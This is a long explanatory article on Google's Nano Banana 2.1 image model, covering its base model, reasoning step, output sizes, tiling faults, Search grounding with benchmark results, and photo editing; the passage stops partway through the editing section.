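# Nano Banana 2.1: Google's October 2026 image model

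## What is Nano Banana 2.1?

Nano Banana 2.1 is an AI model that makes and edits images. Google released it on 6 October 2026. Users can describe the picture they want, or supply a photograph and ask for changes. The model belongs to Gemini, Google's family of general AI models, and "Nano Banana" is Google's name for the Gemini models that make images. On release day it was available in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and developers could build it into their own software. It was Google's newest image model for nine weeks, until *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) announced its successor on 8 December.

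*Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted Google on release day as saying that the model "outperforms our previous models across the board", with the biggest gains in visual design, mask-based editing and subject consistency. "Visual design" is the vaguest of these terms. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 AI 图像模型 Nano Banana 2.1 发布*, a short news item for the Chinese outlet DoNews, took it to mean better composition and a more finished look. In mask-based editing, the user marks a region of a picture and the model changes only that region. Subject consistency means keeping a person, character or product recognisably the same across edits and pictures.

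"Across the board" is a large claim. Google's previous models include Nano Banana Pro, which is bigger and dearer, so on a literal reading Google was announcing that its fast, cheap model had overtaken its expensive one. The notes that Google published for developers the same day are more modest. They compare the new model only with its direct predecessor, Nano Banana 2, and list better visual quality, closer adherence to the request, steadier characters over several rounds of editing, better lettering, and better results in very wide and very tall formats. Mask-based editing is missing from that list, and from the two-sentence entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. (Changelog entries are short, so this is weak evidence of anything.)

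### Image models, with and without a language model

An image model is a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures to produce new ones. For several years the usual kind was a stand-alone text-to-image generator. One part converts the user's words into numbers, and another, typically a diffusion model, starts from random visual noise and removes a little at a time until a picture matching those numbers remains. Such a generator can handle "a lighthouse in a storm" very well, but it does much less well with a request that takes knowledge or reasoning to understand, and it cannot hold a conversation about the result.

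Google retired Imagen, its line of stand-alone image generators, in 2026. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, warned in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that every Imagen model would shut down as early as 17 August and told developers to switch to the Nano Banana models.

Google builds those models by adapting a general language and vision model, known as the base model, to produce pictures as well as text. The request, the earlier conversation and any pictures the user has supplied all go into the same model. This is why a user who has asked for a picture of a street can follow up with "now make it evening" and expect the same street, and why the model can use what the base model learned from text. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the example of a user who asks for a specific type of cloud, which takes some knowledge of meteorology to draw correctly.

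Beebom's *What Is Nano Banana 2 Explained* contrasts this design with "a separate Diffusion-based model". That fairly describes where the model interprets the request but leaves open how it generates the pixels, because a language model could pass its plan to a diffusion stage that draws the image.

Models of this kind process text and images as tokens. A text token is a short string of characters, often part of a word, and an image token is a small piece of a picture's data. Google bills by the token and sets limits in tokens. Google DeepMind's page on Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, lists a maximum input of one million tokens and an image output of "4K" tokens. Here "4K" means roughly four thousand tokens, not 4K picture size.

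The page is a model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is built on, its test results, its limits and the safety checks it went through. Developers who want to use the model work from a separate reference page for the API, the interface through which their software sends requests to Google's. That page, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, lists an input limit of 131,072 tokens for the same model. The limits probably differ because the card covers what the model can take in, while the API page covers what Google's service will accept.

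### Flash and Pro

Google builds Gemini models in several sizes. Pro models are large, slow and expensive to run. Flash models are smaller, and Google designs them for speed and heavy use. Flash-Lite models are even smaller and cheaper. The image models follow the same scheme, and Nano Banana 2.1 is a Flash model, although its name no longer includes "Flash".

The tier is a good guide to price and speed, but a poor guide to quality when the models differ in age. Nano Banana 2, a Flash model, came out three months after Nano Banana Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* reports that people preferred the newer model's pictures overall in Google's own tests. Pro's infographics were more factually accurate, but only when Nano Banana 2 worked without web search. So it is at least possible for a Flash model to beat an older Pro model in every respect, as Google said version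 2.1 does.

### The family

"Nano Banana" began as a placeholder codename for the image model Google released in August 2025, whose technical name is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model became "a viral sensation", as Google product manager Raisinghani (2026) writes in *Nano Banana 2*, and Google kept the name. It has no connection with Gemini Nano, the small Gemini model that runs on phones. According to Beebom, the first Nano Banana stood out for the consistency of its images.

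Google released Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, to developers as a preview on 20 November 2025, two days after the first Gemini 3 language model. Raisinghani says it has "advanced intelligence and studio-quality creative control", and Beebom highlights its editing over many rounds.

Nano Banana 2 followed on 26 February 2026. Fortin and Alessio (2026) introduced it to developers under its technical name, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*. The Decoder's *Google's Nano Banana 2 brings Pro-level image generation to Flash speeds* reported that its selling point was Pro-like ability at Flash speed, for up to 40 per cent less than Pro in the API. According to SiliconANGLE, it was also less likely to omit requested details or add unrequested ones.

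For its first three months, Nano Banana 2 was available in the API as a preview, a trial version that Google could still change or withdraw. Google made it and Nano Banana Pro generally available on 28 May. On the same day, Google added a feature exclusive to Nano Banana 2 that let developers supply a video and get back a thumbnail, film poster or infographic summing it up.

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, on 30 June 2026. It added speed and a low price, generating an image in four seconds and charging $0.034 for the 1K size (about 1,024 pixels on each side of a square image), according to The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*. Google Cloud plans to retire the original Nano Banana in March 2027 and directs businesses still using it to Nano Banana 2 Lite.

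Version 2.1 broke the naming pattern. Every earlier model had a public nickname and a technical name made up of a Gemini version number, a tier and the word "Image". The new model's technical name is Gemini Nano Banana 2.1, and developers call it in code as `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`. It went straight to general release, with no preview listed in Google's notes. On the same day, Google deprecated Nano Banana 2, which means that it still ran but developers should move off it. Google set no date for shutting down the older model.

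### Which Gemini model is it built on?

In the API release notes, Google calls Nano Banana 2.1 "an update to Nano Banana 2 (`gemini-3.1-flash-image`)". In the model card, Google says it is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model from July 2026. These statements can't both be true if "update" means that Google trained the old network further.

The release notes and the card are consistent if the notes name the product that 2.1 replaces and the card names the base model it is built on. The evidence favours this reading. The release notes are a changelog for developers, who mainly need to know which model to swap for which. The phrase about an update appears directly above the notice that Nano Banana 2 is deprecated and that its users should migrate to 2.1, so in context it means that 2.1 succeeds Nano Banana 2.

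Nano Banana 2 also shows that the number in an image model's name can differ from the number of its base. Its technical name, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, suggests a base model called Gemini 3.1 Flash, and Beebom wrote that it uses the abilities of "Gemini 3.1 Flash". But Google DeepMind states in the model card that the base is Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepLearning.AI's *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* also ties the model to Gemini 3 Flash. Google's API notes for those months list no general-purpose model called Gemini 3.1 Flash, only specialised ones for speech and live audio and the smaller Flash-Lite. The "3.1" was a label for the image model, not its base. The names do match for Nano Banana 2 Lite, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*.

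The dates also fit this, though they are weak evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash became generally available on 21 July 2026, eleven weeks before Nano Banana 2.1, and Gemini 3 Flash was released as a preview ten weeks before Nano Banana 2. Two newer Flash models, 3.7 and 3.8, were out by October, so 2.1 did not use the latest base, but adapting a language model to generate images takes time and Google presumably had to pick a base earlier in the summer.

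Nano Banana 2.1 succeeds Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as a product and runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google may have reused training images or methods from the older model, in which case "update" would also describe how the new model was made.

The base matters because its documentation contains much of the image model's description. For the architecture and training data of Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Flash. Google advertised Gemini 3.6 Flash for more efficient token use, better coding and planning, and a lower price than Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which explains the better images in 2.1. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the base and how much from the image training on top of it.

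### What changed from Nano Banana 2

The table lists the differences. The entries on quality and speed are Google's claims. Some come from the API notes, and others from Google's account of the model's November arrival in Google Pics, the company's image creation and editing tool, as reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026). The entry on inputs combines Google's documentation for Nano Banana 2 with the DoNews item on 2.1.

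| | Change in Nano Banana 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 3.6 Flash in place of Gemini 3 Flash |
| Name in the API | `gemini-nano-banana-2.1` in place of `gemini-3.1-flash-image` |
| Inputs | Text, images, video and audio; for Nano Banana 2, Google listed text, images, PDF files and, from May 2026, video |
| Visual quality | Finer detail, more natural light, more accurate textures |
| Following the request | Closer adherence to the user's instructions |
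| Editing | Fewer changes that the user did not ask for |
| Subject consistency | Characters keep their appearance better over several rounds |
| Text in images | Cleaner and more accurate, in new images and in edits |
| Panoramic formats | Better results at width-to-height ratios of 4:1, 8:1, 1:4 and 1:8 |
| Speed | About the same |

Google says in its API notes that the new model keeps "Flash-level speed and cost efficiency". For Google Pics, however, the company claimed only that it runs nearly as fast as the previous model, which suggests a small slowdown, at least in that product.

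## How does it turn a request into a picture of up to 4K?

Suppose a teacher wants a poster for a geography lesson and types, "Make a wide infographic of a volcano in cross-section, with five labels: ash cloud, crater, vent, lava flow and magma chamber." The model has to arrange the picture, spell the five labels correctly, attach each one to the right part of the volcano, and produce anything from one million to nearly nineteen million pixels. Google has published a lot about the inputs, the settings and the finished file, but very little about how the model makes the pixels.

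### What the model accepts

The teacher's request is plain text, but it could also include a rough sketch, a photograph of last year's poster or a video of an eruption. Google's main guide for developers, *Nano Banana image generation*, lists text, images, video or a combination of them as inputs. A developer can upload a video file or link to a public YouTube video, and the model takes themes and key events from the frames.

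杨 also listed audio as an input to Nano Banana 2.1. That is very probably a mistake, because Google states in the guide that image generation does not support audio. The confusion may come from the stock description in Google's model cards, which fits the Gemini family in general. In the card for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind describes a model that can comprehend text, images, audio and video, but the "Inputs" list, which is specific to the image model, includes only text and images. A video's soundtrack probably plays no part either, since Google mentions only the frames in its account of video input.

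The sources disagree about PDF files mostly because they label inputs differently. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists PDF and plain text files of up to 50 MB as inputs to the older model, while the model card treats documents as a kind of text. For 2.1, Google's guide names only the broad input types. The newer model probably accepts PDFs too.

There is plenty of room for pictures. Nano Banana 2 uses 1,120 tokens for each input image, according to Google Cloud, so the maximum of 14 images comes to 15,680 tokens, about 12 per cent of the 131,072 that the service accepts. Video is much hungrier: about 25 minutes of it fills the whole allowance. (These figures are for the older model, and 2.1 may differ.)

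### Planning the picture

Given a request, Nano Banana 2.1 first generates intermediate reasoning, which Google calls "thinking". Part of this is text, which developers can inspect. The model also produces up to two interim images, which Google says are "to test composition and logic". The user receives the last image made during thinking.

For the volcano, the reasoning might go roughly like this. The format is wide, so the cone goes in the middle with free space on both sides for labels. The magma chamber sits at the bottom, the vent runs up from it to the crater, the ash cloud rises above and the lava flows down the right-hand slope. Two labels go on the left and three on the right, each with a line to its part. A trial image may then show the line for "vent" ending at the crater, and the next image can correct it. (This is an illustration, not a record of an actual run.)

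A generator that goes directly from prompt to pixels has nowhere to keep count of what it draws. The words "five labels" are one influence among many on the picture, and a volcano with four labels, or with "crater" twice, is still very similar to the infographics in the training data. A written plan lists the five labels separately, each with its own wording and position, and the model can use that list as input when it draws. The plan also helps with layout, because it reserves space for the last label before the first one can take it up. It fixes the spelling as text, which language models handle well, so the drawing stage only has to get the shapes of the letters right.

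In the guide, Google advises users to do some of this planning themselves, by generating the wording before asking for an image that contains it and by breaking a complicated scene into steps. The model's own planning is therefore probably not always enough.

A good plan also isn't enough if the drawing stage can't carry it out. Google DeepMind says Nano Banana 2 struggled with long paragraphs and small text, which was often blurry at 1K, and sometimes confused left and right. All of these weaknesses matter for a labelled diagram. Google claims better lettering for 2.1, but it is still much safer to request five short labels than five paragraphs of explanation.

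Developers can set the thinking level to minimal, medium or high, but they can't turn thinking off. Nano Banana 2 had only minimal and high, with minimal as the default. The default in 2.1 is medium. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives the same default for the base model, so the image model may have kept that setting.

A developer who only replaces the old model's name with the new one now gets more reasoning on each request. Google bills for thinking tokens, though not for the interim images. More reasoning also takes more time, which could be why Google described 2.1 in Google Pics as nearly as fast as its predecessor, though Google Pics may not use the default reasoning setting.

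It is harder to say how much thinking improves the pictures. Google turned on thinking and web search together in its published tests of Nano Banana 2, so the results don't show the separate effect of each.

### From plan to pixels: what Google has disclosed

Google has named the base model of Nano Banana 2.1, which accounts for how the system reads and reasons about a request but not how it produces a picture.

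Google was no more open about the predecessor, Nano Banana 2. The model card lists the chips used in training (Google's own TPUs) and the software (JAX and ML Pathways), but the only detail it gives about the architecture is the name of the base model.

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes the older model as a "mixture-of-experts transformer" with an "undisclosed rendering model". A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A mixture-of-experts transformer has many specialised parts but uses only a few for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. According to the article, Google has also not disclosed the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods. Google has named a newer base for 2.1, but that does not reveal any of these details.

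The term "rendering model" suggests that a separate network draws the picture. This is a plausible assumption, but researchers have found several ways to generate pictures with a system built around a language model, and some don't need a separate network.

### The known ways of joining a language model to image production

One way is to treat a picture as a kind of text. A first network compresses the picture into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer learns to predict those codes one after another, just as a language model predicts the next word. OpenAI's original DALL-E, from 2021, worked like this. It represented a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as a grid of 32 by 32 codes, 1,024 in all, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. To make a new picture, the transformer produces the codes in order, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. In symbols, the probability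 of a picture with codes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, given a prompt $c$, is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c).$$

This approach lets text and pictures share one network and one method of training. But the model produces the codes one at a time, which is slow for large pictures, and it can't go back to change an early code. If it draws the volcano from the top down, the size of the ash cloud is already fixed by the time it reaches the magma chamber. This makes it especially useful to write a plan beforehand.

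Diffusion works on the whole picture at once. In training, a computer takes a real picture $x_0$, mixes it with a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and has a network estimate the noise from the mixture:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ rises. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and runs this process in reverse, guided by the prompt. Broad shapes appear before fine texture. Most systems save computation by doing this on a compressed version of the picture. The first Stable Diffusion models, from 2022, compressed a 512 by 512 pixel picture to a 64 by 64 grid, and a decoder then restored the full size.

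Diffusion models render texture and light well, but they cannot reason in words on their own. Older systems relied on a fairly small text encoder to interpret the prompt, which is one reason they often drew the wrong number of objects and garbled lettering.

Hybrids are meant to combine the benefits of both. In the simpler kind, a language model reads the request, and its internal representation of the request guides a separate diffusion model that draws the picture. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from 2025, works this way. The other kind uses a single network for both jobs. In Transfusion, which researchers at Meta and their colleagues presented in 2024, one transformer learned to predict the next token for text and to remove noise for pictures, so it could switch from writing to drawing within the same sequence.

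Any of these designs could account for what users of Nano Banana 2.1 see. They can all follow a written plan, produce a trial image before the final one, and take an earlier picture as input, so the model's behaviour alone isn't enough to identify its design.

### 1K, 2K and 4K

The API returns the picture as PNG or JPEG data, with some text by default, though a developer can ask for the image alone. The developer can also choose a size of 1K (the default), 2K or 4K. The K must be uppercase, because the API rejects "4k". Nano Banana 2 had a smaller option of 512 by 512 pixels, useful for quick drafts, but Google states that 2.1 does not support it.

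The names 1K, 2K and 4K refer to the side of a square picture, so each step doubles the side and quadruples the number of pixels. A 1K square has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pixels, a 2K square has 4,194,304 and a 4K square has 16,777,216. A 4K square has about twice as many pixels as a "4K" television, which is named for its width of 3,840 pixels and is only 2,160 pixels high.

The picture's size limits how large the teacher's poster can be. At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for print, a 16:9 picture is about 12 centimetres wide at 1K and 47 at 4K.

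Images in other shapes have roughly the same number of pixels. The table gives the dimensions for five of the 14 aspect ratios that Google lists for Nano Banana 2.1, and the number of tokens Google counts for an image of each size.

| Width to height | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| 2:3 | 848 × 1,264 | 1,696 × 2,528 | 3,392 × 5,056 |
| 16:9 | 1,376 × 768 | 2,752 × 1,536 | 5,504 × 3,072 |
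| 4:1 | 2,048 × 512 | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,192 × 2,048 |
| 8:1 | 3,072 × 384 | 6,144 × 768 | 12,288 × 1,536 |
| Output tokens, any shape | 1,120 | 1,680 | 2,520 |

Google describes 1K, 2K and 4K as "built-in generation capabilities", which means developers don't need a separate upscaling tool. The description doesn't establish whether the model generates all 16 million pixels of a 4K image directly or whether Google's system makes a smaller picture and enlarges it. Many image systems do the latter, using a second network that adds plausible fine detail.

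Every 2K picture in the table is exactly twice as wide and twice as tall as its 1K counterpart, and every 4K picture is exactly four times as wide and tall. This is only weak evidence that the system makes the small version first, because using exact multiples is also the simplest way to define a set of sizes.

Google counts 1,120 tokens for a 1K picture and 2,520 for a 4K one. If each token stood for a patch of fixed size, the 4K picture would take 16 × 1,120 = 17,920. Each size has four times as many pixels as the one below it but only 1.5 times as many tokens. For Nano Banana Pro, Google counts 1,120 tokens at both 1K and 2K. Either a token covers far more of the picture at the larger sizes, or a later step supplies much of the detail, or Google chose the counts to set prices. The constant factor of 1.5 makes the pricing explanation more convincing than the two based on how the network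 works.

The answer would affect the lettering on the volcano poster. An upscaler can sharpen the edges of a letter, but it works from the small picture. If "magma" was illegible at 1K, the enlarged version may well contain crisp letters that spell something else. A model that drew directly at 4K would have 16 times as many pixels for each letter from the start.

### Panoramas and the tiling fault

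If the user supplies a picture, the new one matches its size by default. Otherwise the model produces a square. Developers can choose any of 14 aspect ratios, from ordinary photographic formats to strips eight times as long as they are wide. Google DeepMind introduced the most extreme ones, 1:4, 4:1, 1:8 and 8:1, with Nano Banana 2, and Nano Banana Pro doesn't offer them. They suit web banners, timelines and classroom friezes.

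These formats are very short or narrow at 1K. An 8:1 panorama is only 384 pixels high, which leaves few pixels for a line of lettering, so 2K or 4K is a better choice for a labelled panorama. At those sizes, the older model produced tiling artefacts in the four panoramic ratios, which Google lists as fixed in 2.1 in its API notes.

Tiling artefacts are patches that repeat across a picture or meet in visible seams. The best public description is for other formats, in *4K image generation produces repeating tiled background artifacts*, a thread on Google's developer forum where users of Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro reported the fault in product photographs. One had asked for a shoe on a plain white background at 4K. The shoe was often fine, but the background contained large, repeated squares of a texture like cloth or paper, with soft edges between them. Another user kept finding a noisy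 square in the top left corner of 16:9 pictures, along with faint stripes in people's skin.

Users found the fault both on Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, and through Google's cloud service, so Replicate was probably not the cause. It affected both PNG and JPEG files, which makes file compression an unlikely cause. Asking more firmly for a plain background didn't reliably help, but lower resolutions or different ratios did. Several users said the problem began with the switch from the preview versions to the general release. A respondent, apparently from Google, reproduced it and wrote that they had "informed the team internally".

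The users suspected upscaling. Google did not confirm this in the thread, but large pictures are generally prone to such faults because of the computation they require. In a transformer, each position in the picture exchanges information with every other position, so 16 times as many positions means 256 times as many pairs, and the computation required soon becomes prohibitive. A common remedy is to process a large picture in overlapping squares and blend the edges, but each square then gets little information about the others. The shoe has plenty of detail to guide the result, while a square of blank white has almost none. If the network adds a faint texture to one blank square, it is likely to add nearly the same texture to the next, and blending softens the seams without removing the repetition.

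Panoramas can have a second problem. A network learns how the parts of a picture relate to one another from the shapes and sizes in its training data, which probably include few strips 12,288 pixels long. Far outside that range, image models tend to repeat the composition instead of extending it across the whole picture, so a mountain range may have the same peak three times. More training on long formats can help, as can giving each square a small version of the whole picture as a guide, but Google hasn't said what it changed.

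The forum reports make it more likely that the older models had a separate step for high resolution. The fault affects the background but not the main object, and appears mostly at larger sizes, so it looks like it comes from a late stage in the process. However, a single network that processes the picture in squares could produce the same pattern, and the thread is about Nano Banana 2 and Pro, so it is poor evidence about how 2.1 works. It is also unclear how much the fix covers, because Google mentions panoramas, while the users in the thread were making square and 16:9 pictures. A photographer shooting shoes on a white background would need to test 2.1 at 4K before relying on it.

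## How does it use Google Search when it makes an image?

Nano Banana 2.1 can look up facts through Google Search while it works on a picture, which Google calls Search grounding. The volcano poster needs only facts that were settled long before Google trained the model. If the teacher wants a poster about last week's eruption, the model has to look up the date and the height of the ash cloud because it can't have learned them in training.

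### Two knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives the base model's cutoff as March 2026, but Google warns in the model card for Nano Banana 2.1 that the image model's knowledge may reach only to January 2025 in some domains. When the model came out in October 2026, its knowledge was therefore at least six months out of date, and may have been about twenty months out of date in some domains.

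Google Cloud also lists January 2025 as the cutoff for Nano Banana 2. Google may have reused pictures from the older model's training, in which case 2.1's training data could include text about an event in late 2025 but no pictures of it. Or most of the base model's own data may end in January 2025, with later additions on only some subjects. (Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash rather than from scratch.) Either way, users have reason to be wary of anything that appeared after January 2025.

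Image generators also make mistakes with rare subjects, even old ones. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 31,537 characters, objects and other things that people had asked image generators to draw, and 93.1 per cent of them appeared in only one prompt. No practical training set covers them all. For example, when asked to draw the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, generators produce "a polished, confident fabrication". The organisers had chosen the mascot's design in 2022, so rarity probably explains this failure better than the cutoff does.

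Unlike a language model, an image generator usually can't reply that it doesn't know something. Wang and colleagues point out that it is trained to produce a picture for every prompt. The invented mascot is as sharp and well lit as a correct one. Google DeepMind described Nano Banana 2 as "still limited" in world knowledge and factuality, and its model card for the newer base model still warns of hallucinations, meaning false information presented as fact.

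### Web search and image search

Search grounding comes in two kinds. Web search gives the model facts as text, such as a temperature, a date or the spelling of a name, but no pictures from the results. Image search gives it pictures from the web that show what something looks like.

Fortin and Alessio introduced image search with Nano Banana 2 in February 2026, and version 2.1 has it too. Nano Banana Pro has only web search, and Nano Banana 2 Lite has neither. Their demonstration app, "Window Seat", used both web and image search to draw the view from a window somewhere in the world, with pictures of the place for the scenery and live data for the weather.

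Whether a request needs text, pictures or both depends on what information is missing. In Wang and colleagues' classification, a timeline of Chinese dynasties needs text, because a picture of an emperor doesn't give the dates of a reign. A video game character needs pictures, because no description fully specifies a costume. An alebrije, a brightly painted folk-art creature from Mexico, needs pictures to show its patterns and text to explain how it differs from an ordinary dragon.

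### From the request to the list of sources

A developer turns on web search by adding the `google_search` tool to the request. To get pictures as well, the developer lists `image_search` under the `search_types` setting. Image search also works without web search.

The tool lets the model search but doesn't require it to. Drawing a cartoon cat, for example, hardly requires a search. Users can make a search more likely by asking for one, as Google does in a sample prompt that begins "Use image search to find accurate images of a resplendent quetzal bird".

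If the model searches, it writes the queries itself. Text from the Google Search results is added to the user's request, and the model can use it to plan the picture. Pictures from image search serve as what Google calls "visual context". The model probably takes them in much as it does a user's reference images, though Google doesn't say so in the guide. Google also doesn't explain how the model chooses between search results, although the choice matters a great deal.

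The developer gets the image and a record of the search, which includes a block of search suggestions ready to display and citations that link parts of the accompanying text to web pages. The older version of the interface returns the top three web sources behind the image. Because the citations are attached to text, they can show that the model used a certain page but not which number in the picture came from it, so anyone checking a chart has to open the pages and compare.

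Developers who use image search must display the search suggestions. In the guide to the older interface, written for Nano Banana 2, Google also requires a recognisable link to the web page that contains the source image, not just to the image file. If an app shows the source images, users must be able to reach each image's page in a single click. For 2.1, Google refers developers to its terms of service for the full rules.

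### Example: this week's weather

Google's example for web search is a chart of the next five days' weather in San Francisco, with a drawing of what to wear each day. The model has to look up the forecast because it is always newer than the training data.

The model might search for "San Francisco five-day forecast" and find text with a high, a low and a short description for each day. It then plans five columns, puts the temperatures in them, and chooses a raincoat for the wet day and a light jacket for the foggy one. It can already draw raincoats and sun symbols, so web search is enough.

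Plenty can still go wrong. The page may be a day old, or it may give the forecast for the San Francisco in Argentina. The model may swap two columns or mix Fahrenheit with Celsius. Even small error rates add up, because the chart contains ten temperatures. If the model had a 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of a chart with no mistakes would be

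$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82.$$

(The 98 per cent is made up for illustration.)

A correct chart also goes out of date quickly. In its guide to Nano Banana 2, Runware, which offers the model to developers, advises treating each such image as a snapshot, since the same prompt will fetch new data tomorrow.

### Example: a quetzal, a church and a butterfly

Google's prompt asks for a wallpaper of a resplendent quetzal, a bird of Central American cloud forests. The male is green with a red belly, and its tail plumes can be longer than the rest of its body. A model could learn all this from text and still draw the plumes fanned out like a peacock's instead of hanging down in loose streamers. A few photographs show the model how the plumes hang, and it can then change the pose, light and background to suit the wallpaper.

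Google has also demonstrated image search with a church in the French town of Voiron, according to The Decoder. Without a picture, a model would probably draw a convincing French church that doesn't match the real one.

Another of Google's sample prompts, which asks for a painting of a Timareta butterfly, is harder. This South American butterfly closely resembles several of its relatives because they share warning colours that keep birds away. An image search can easily return the wrong species, and the model may then copy that species' wings.

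### People

Like Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana 2.1 can't use real images of people from the web when it uses Google Search to make a picture. A user who wants a picture of a public figure must therefore rely on what the model learned in training or supply a photograph. *Developer Guide* (2026), a tutorial for Nano Banana 2, combines Search with a picture of a real person to make a travel brochure for Japan.

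The limit may affect images of clothing as well as portraits, because most photographs of a film costume, a football kit or a gown from an awards ceremony have a person in them. If Google excludes all such photographs, the model loses the best evidence of what the clothes look like.

### How much does search help?

Researchers tried retrieving pictures for image generators well before Google did, at first from fixed databases and by 2025 from the live web. Most recent studies use a search agent, a separate language model that searches, reads and chooses pictures, then gives the image model a rewritten prompt and some references.

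In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent and tested it on KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts that require outside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the pictures. Visual correctness and the accuracy of any text in the picture each made up 40 per cent of the score. Faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetics made up the rest.

*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. Its 500 prompts all concern things in the news in July 2026, such as new cars, team kits and film posters. Li and colleagues kept a subject only if at least half of its top image results showed the wrong thing. An AI judge scored the pictures mainly on whether the subject looked right. Li and colleagues' own agent, Ranger, could use only search results from up to three days after the news broke.

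| Test | Image model | Score without an added agent | Score with the researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowGen | Qwen-Image | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| KnowGen | Seedream 4.5 | 31.0 | 47.3 |
| KnowGen | Nano Banana Pro | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| July 2026 news | Nano Banana Pro | 26.1 | 58.9 |
| July 2026 news | Nano Banana 2 | 34.9 | Not tested |
| July 2026 news | GPT-Image-2 | 26.4 | Not tested |

Scores are out of 100 and aren't comparable between the two tests. Neither study tested Nano Banana 2.1. In the test on July news, the three models in the middle column had their built-in web search switched on.

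On KnowGen, the agent raised the score of Qwen-Image, an open model with no search of its own, by 16 points, but raised Nano Banana Pro's by only 3. Pro's gain came from visual correctness, which rose from 30.5 to 43.0 on prompts about popular culture and news, while its text accuracy barely changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that Pro could already look up facts but not pictures. This is a good argument for the image search in Nano Banana 2 and 2.1, though the benchmark may overstate Pro's performance because they used Pro to make the reference pictures for scoring.

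Pro gained much more on the July news prompts, which depend almost entirely on what something new looks like. Nano Banana 2 beat Pro on those prompts by almost nine points. Image search could be the reason, but the two models differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues describe the setting as "built-in web search", which might not include images.

### What search cannot repair

Even with search, Nano Banana 2 scored only 34.9 on the July news prompts. Li and colleagues identify three causes. Soon after something appears, there are few pictures of it, and search engines may not have indexed them. Pictures of similar things crowd out the right ones, so a search for a club's new kit also returns last season's. And a photograph may show the right thing among several others, and the image model tends to copy those too.

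Nano Banana Pro's score depended heavily on the references it was given. It scored 31.6 with references from an agent that found the right picture for 23 per cent of the prompts. With an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which found the right picture for 52 per cent, it scored 47.6, and with Ranger, which did so for 67 per cent, it scored 58.9. Since the image model was the same each time, much of its poor score with built-in search came from the search rather than the image generation.

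Ranger is a small model with 8 billion parameters. It first reads about the subject to learn what distinguishes it, then checks candidate pictures against their source pages and against one another, and crops out whatever doesn't belong. In the 102 cases where it cropped a picture, the crop improved the likeness in Pro's images by 3.8 points. Google could presumably build similar checks into its own search, and may have done so in 2.1. Google's guide seems to list Search grounding among the improvements over Nano Banana 2, but gives no figures for it.

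A correct reference doesn't guarantee a correct picture either. Feng and colleagues found cases where their agent had gathered the right information and Qwen-Image still got the details of several characters wrong. Nano Banana 2.1 probably draws much better than Qwen-Image, but the weather chart shows how a model could similarly have the right numbers and still draw them wrong.

Searching can also make a picture worse. Wang and colleagues found that an agent that searched for every prompt lowered the quality of a substantial fraction of the images, because the open models they tested treated everything they received as authoritative and copied irrelevant details and styles. On KnowGen, Pro's aesthetics score fell by four to six points when it used the agent's references. Stronger image models also gain less from searching because they have more built-in knowledge. For a volcano in cross-section,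 the teacher can probably leave Search off.

Searching by hand is often safest for anything new or easily confused. Someone who knows the subject can tell a team's current kit from last season's, crop the right photograph and give it to the model as a reference image.

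## How does it edit photographs and combine several images?

Thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for "a living room with a brown leather sofa". Very few would if the user supplies a photograph of their own living room and asks for a brown sofa in place of the blue one, because the wallpaper, the clock and the family portrait on the wall have to stay as they are.

A model can fail at either half of the job. If it returned the photograph untouched, it would preserve everything and edit nothing. If it drew a beautiful new room around a brown sofa, it would follow the instruction and lose the user's home. Researchers therefore usually score the two separately. A simple measure of unwanted change compares the original $x$ with the result $y$ over the set $U$ of pixels that should have stayed the same:

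$$D=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p\in U}|y_p-x_p|.$$

Deciding what belongs in $U$ is the hard part. Leather reflects the window and casts a brownish tint on the rug, so some pixels outside the sofa should change too. One of Google's sample prompts is to repaint a photograph of a city street in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. $D$ is useless there because every pixel should change while the buildings and cars stay in place.

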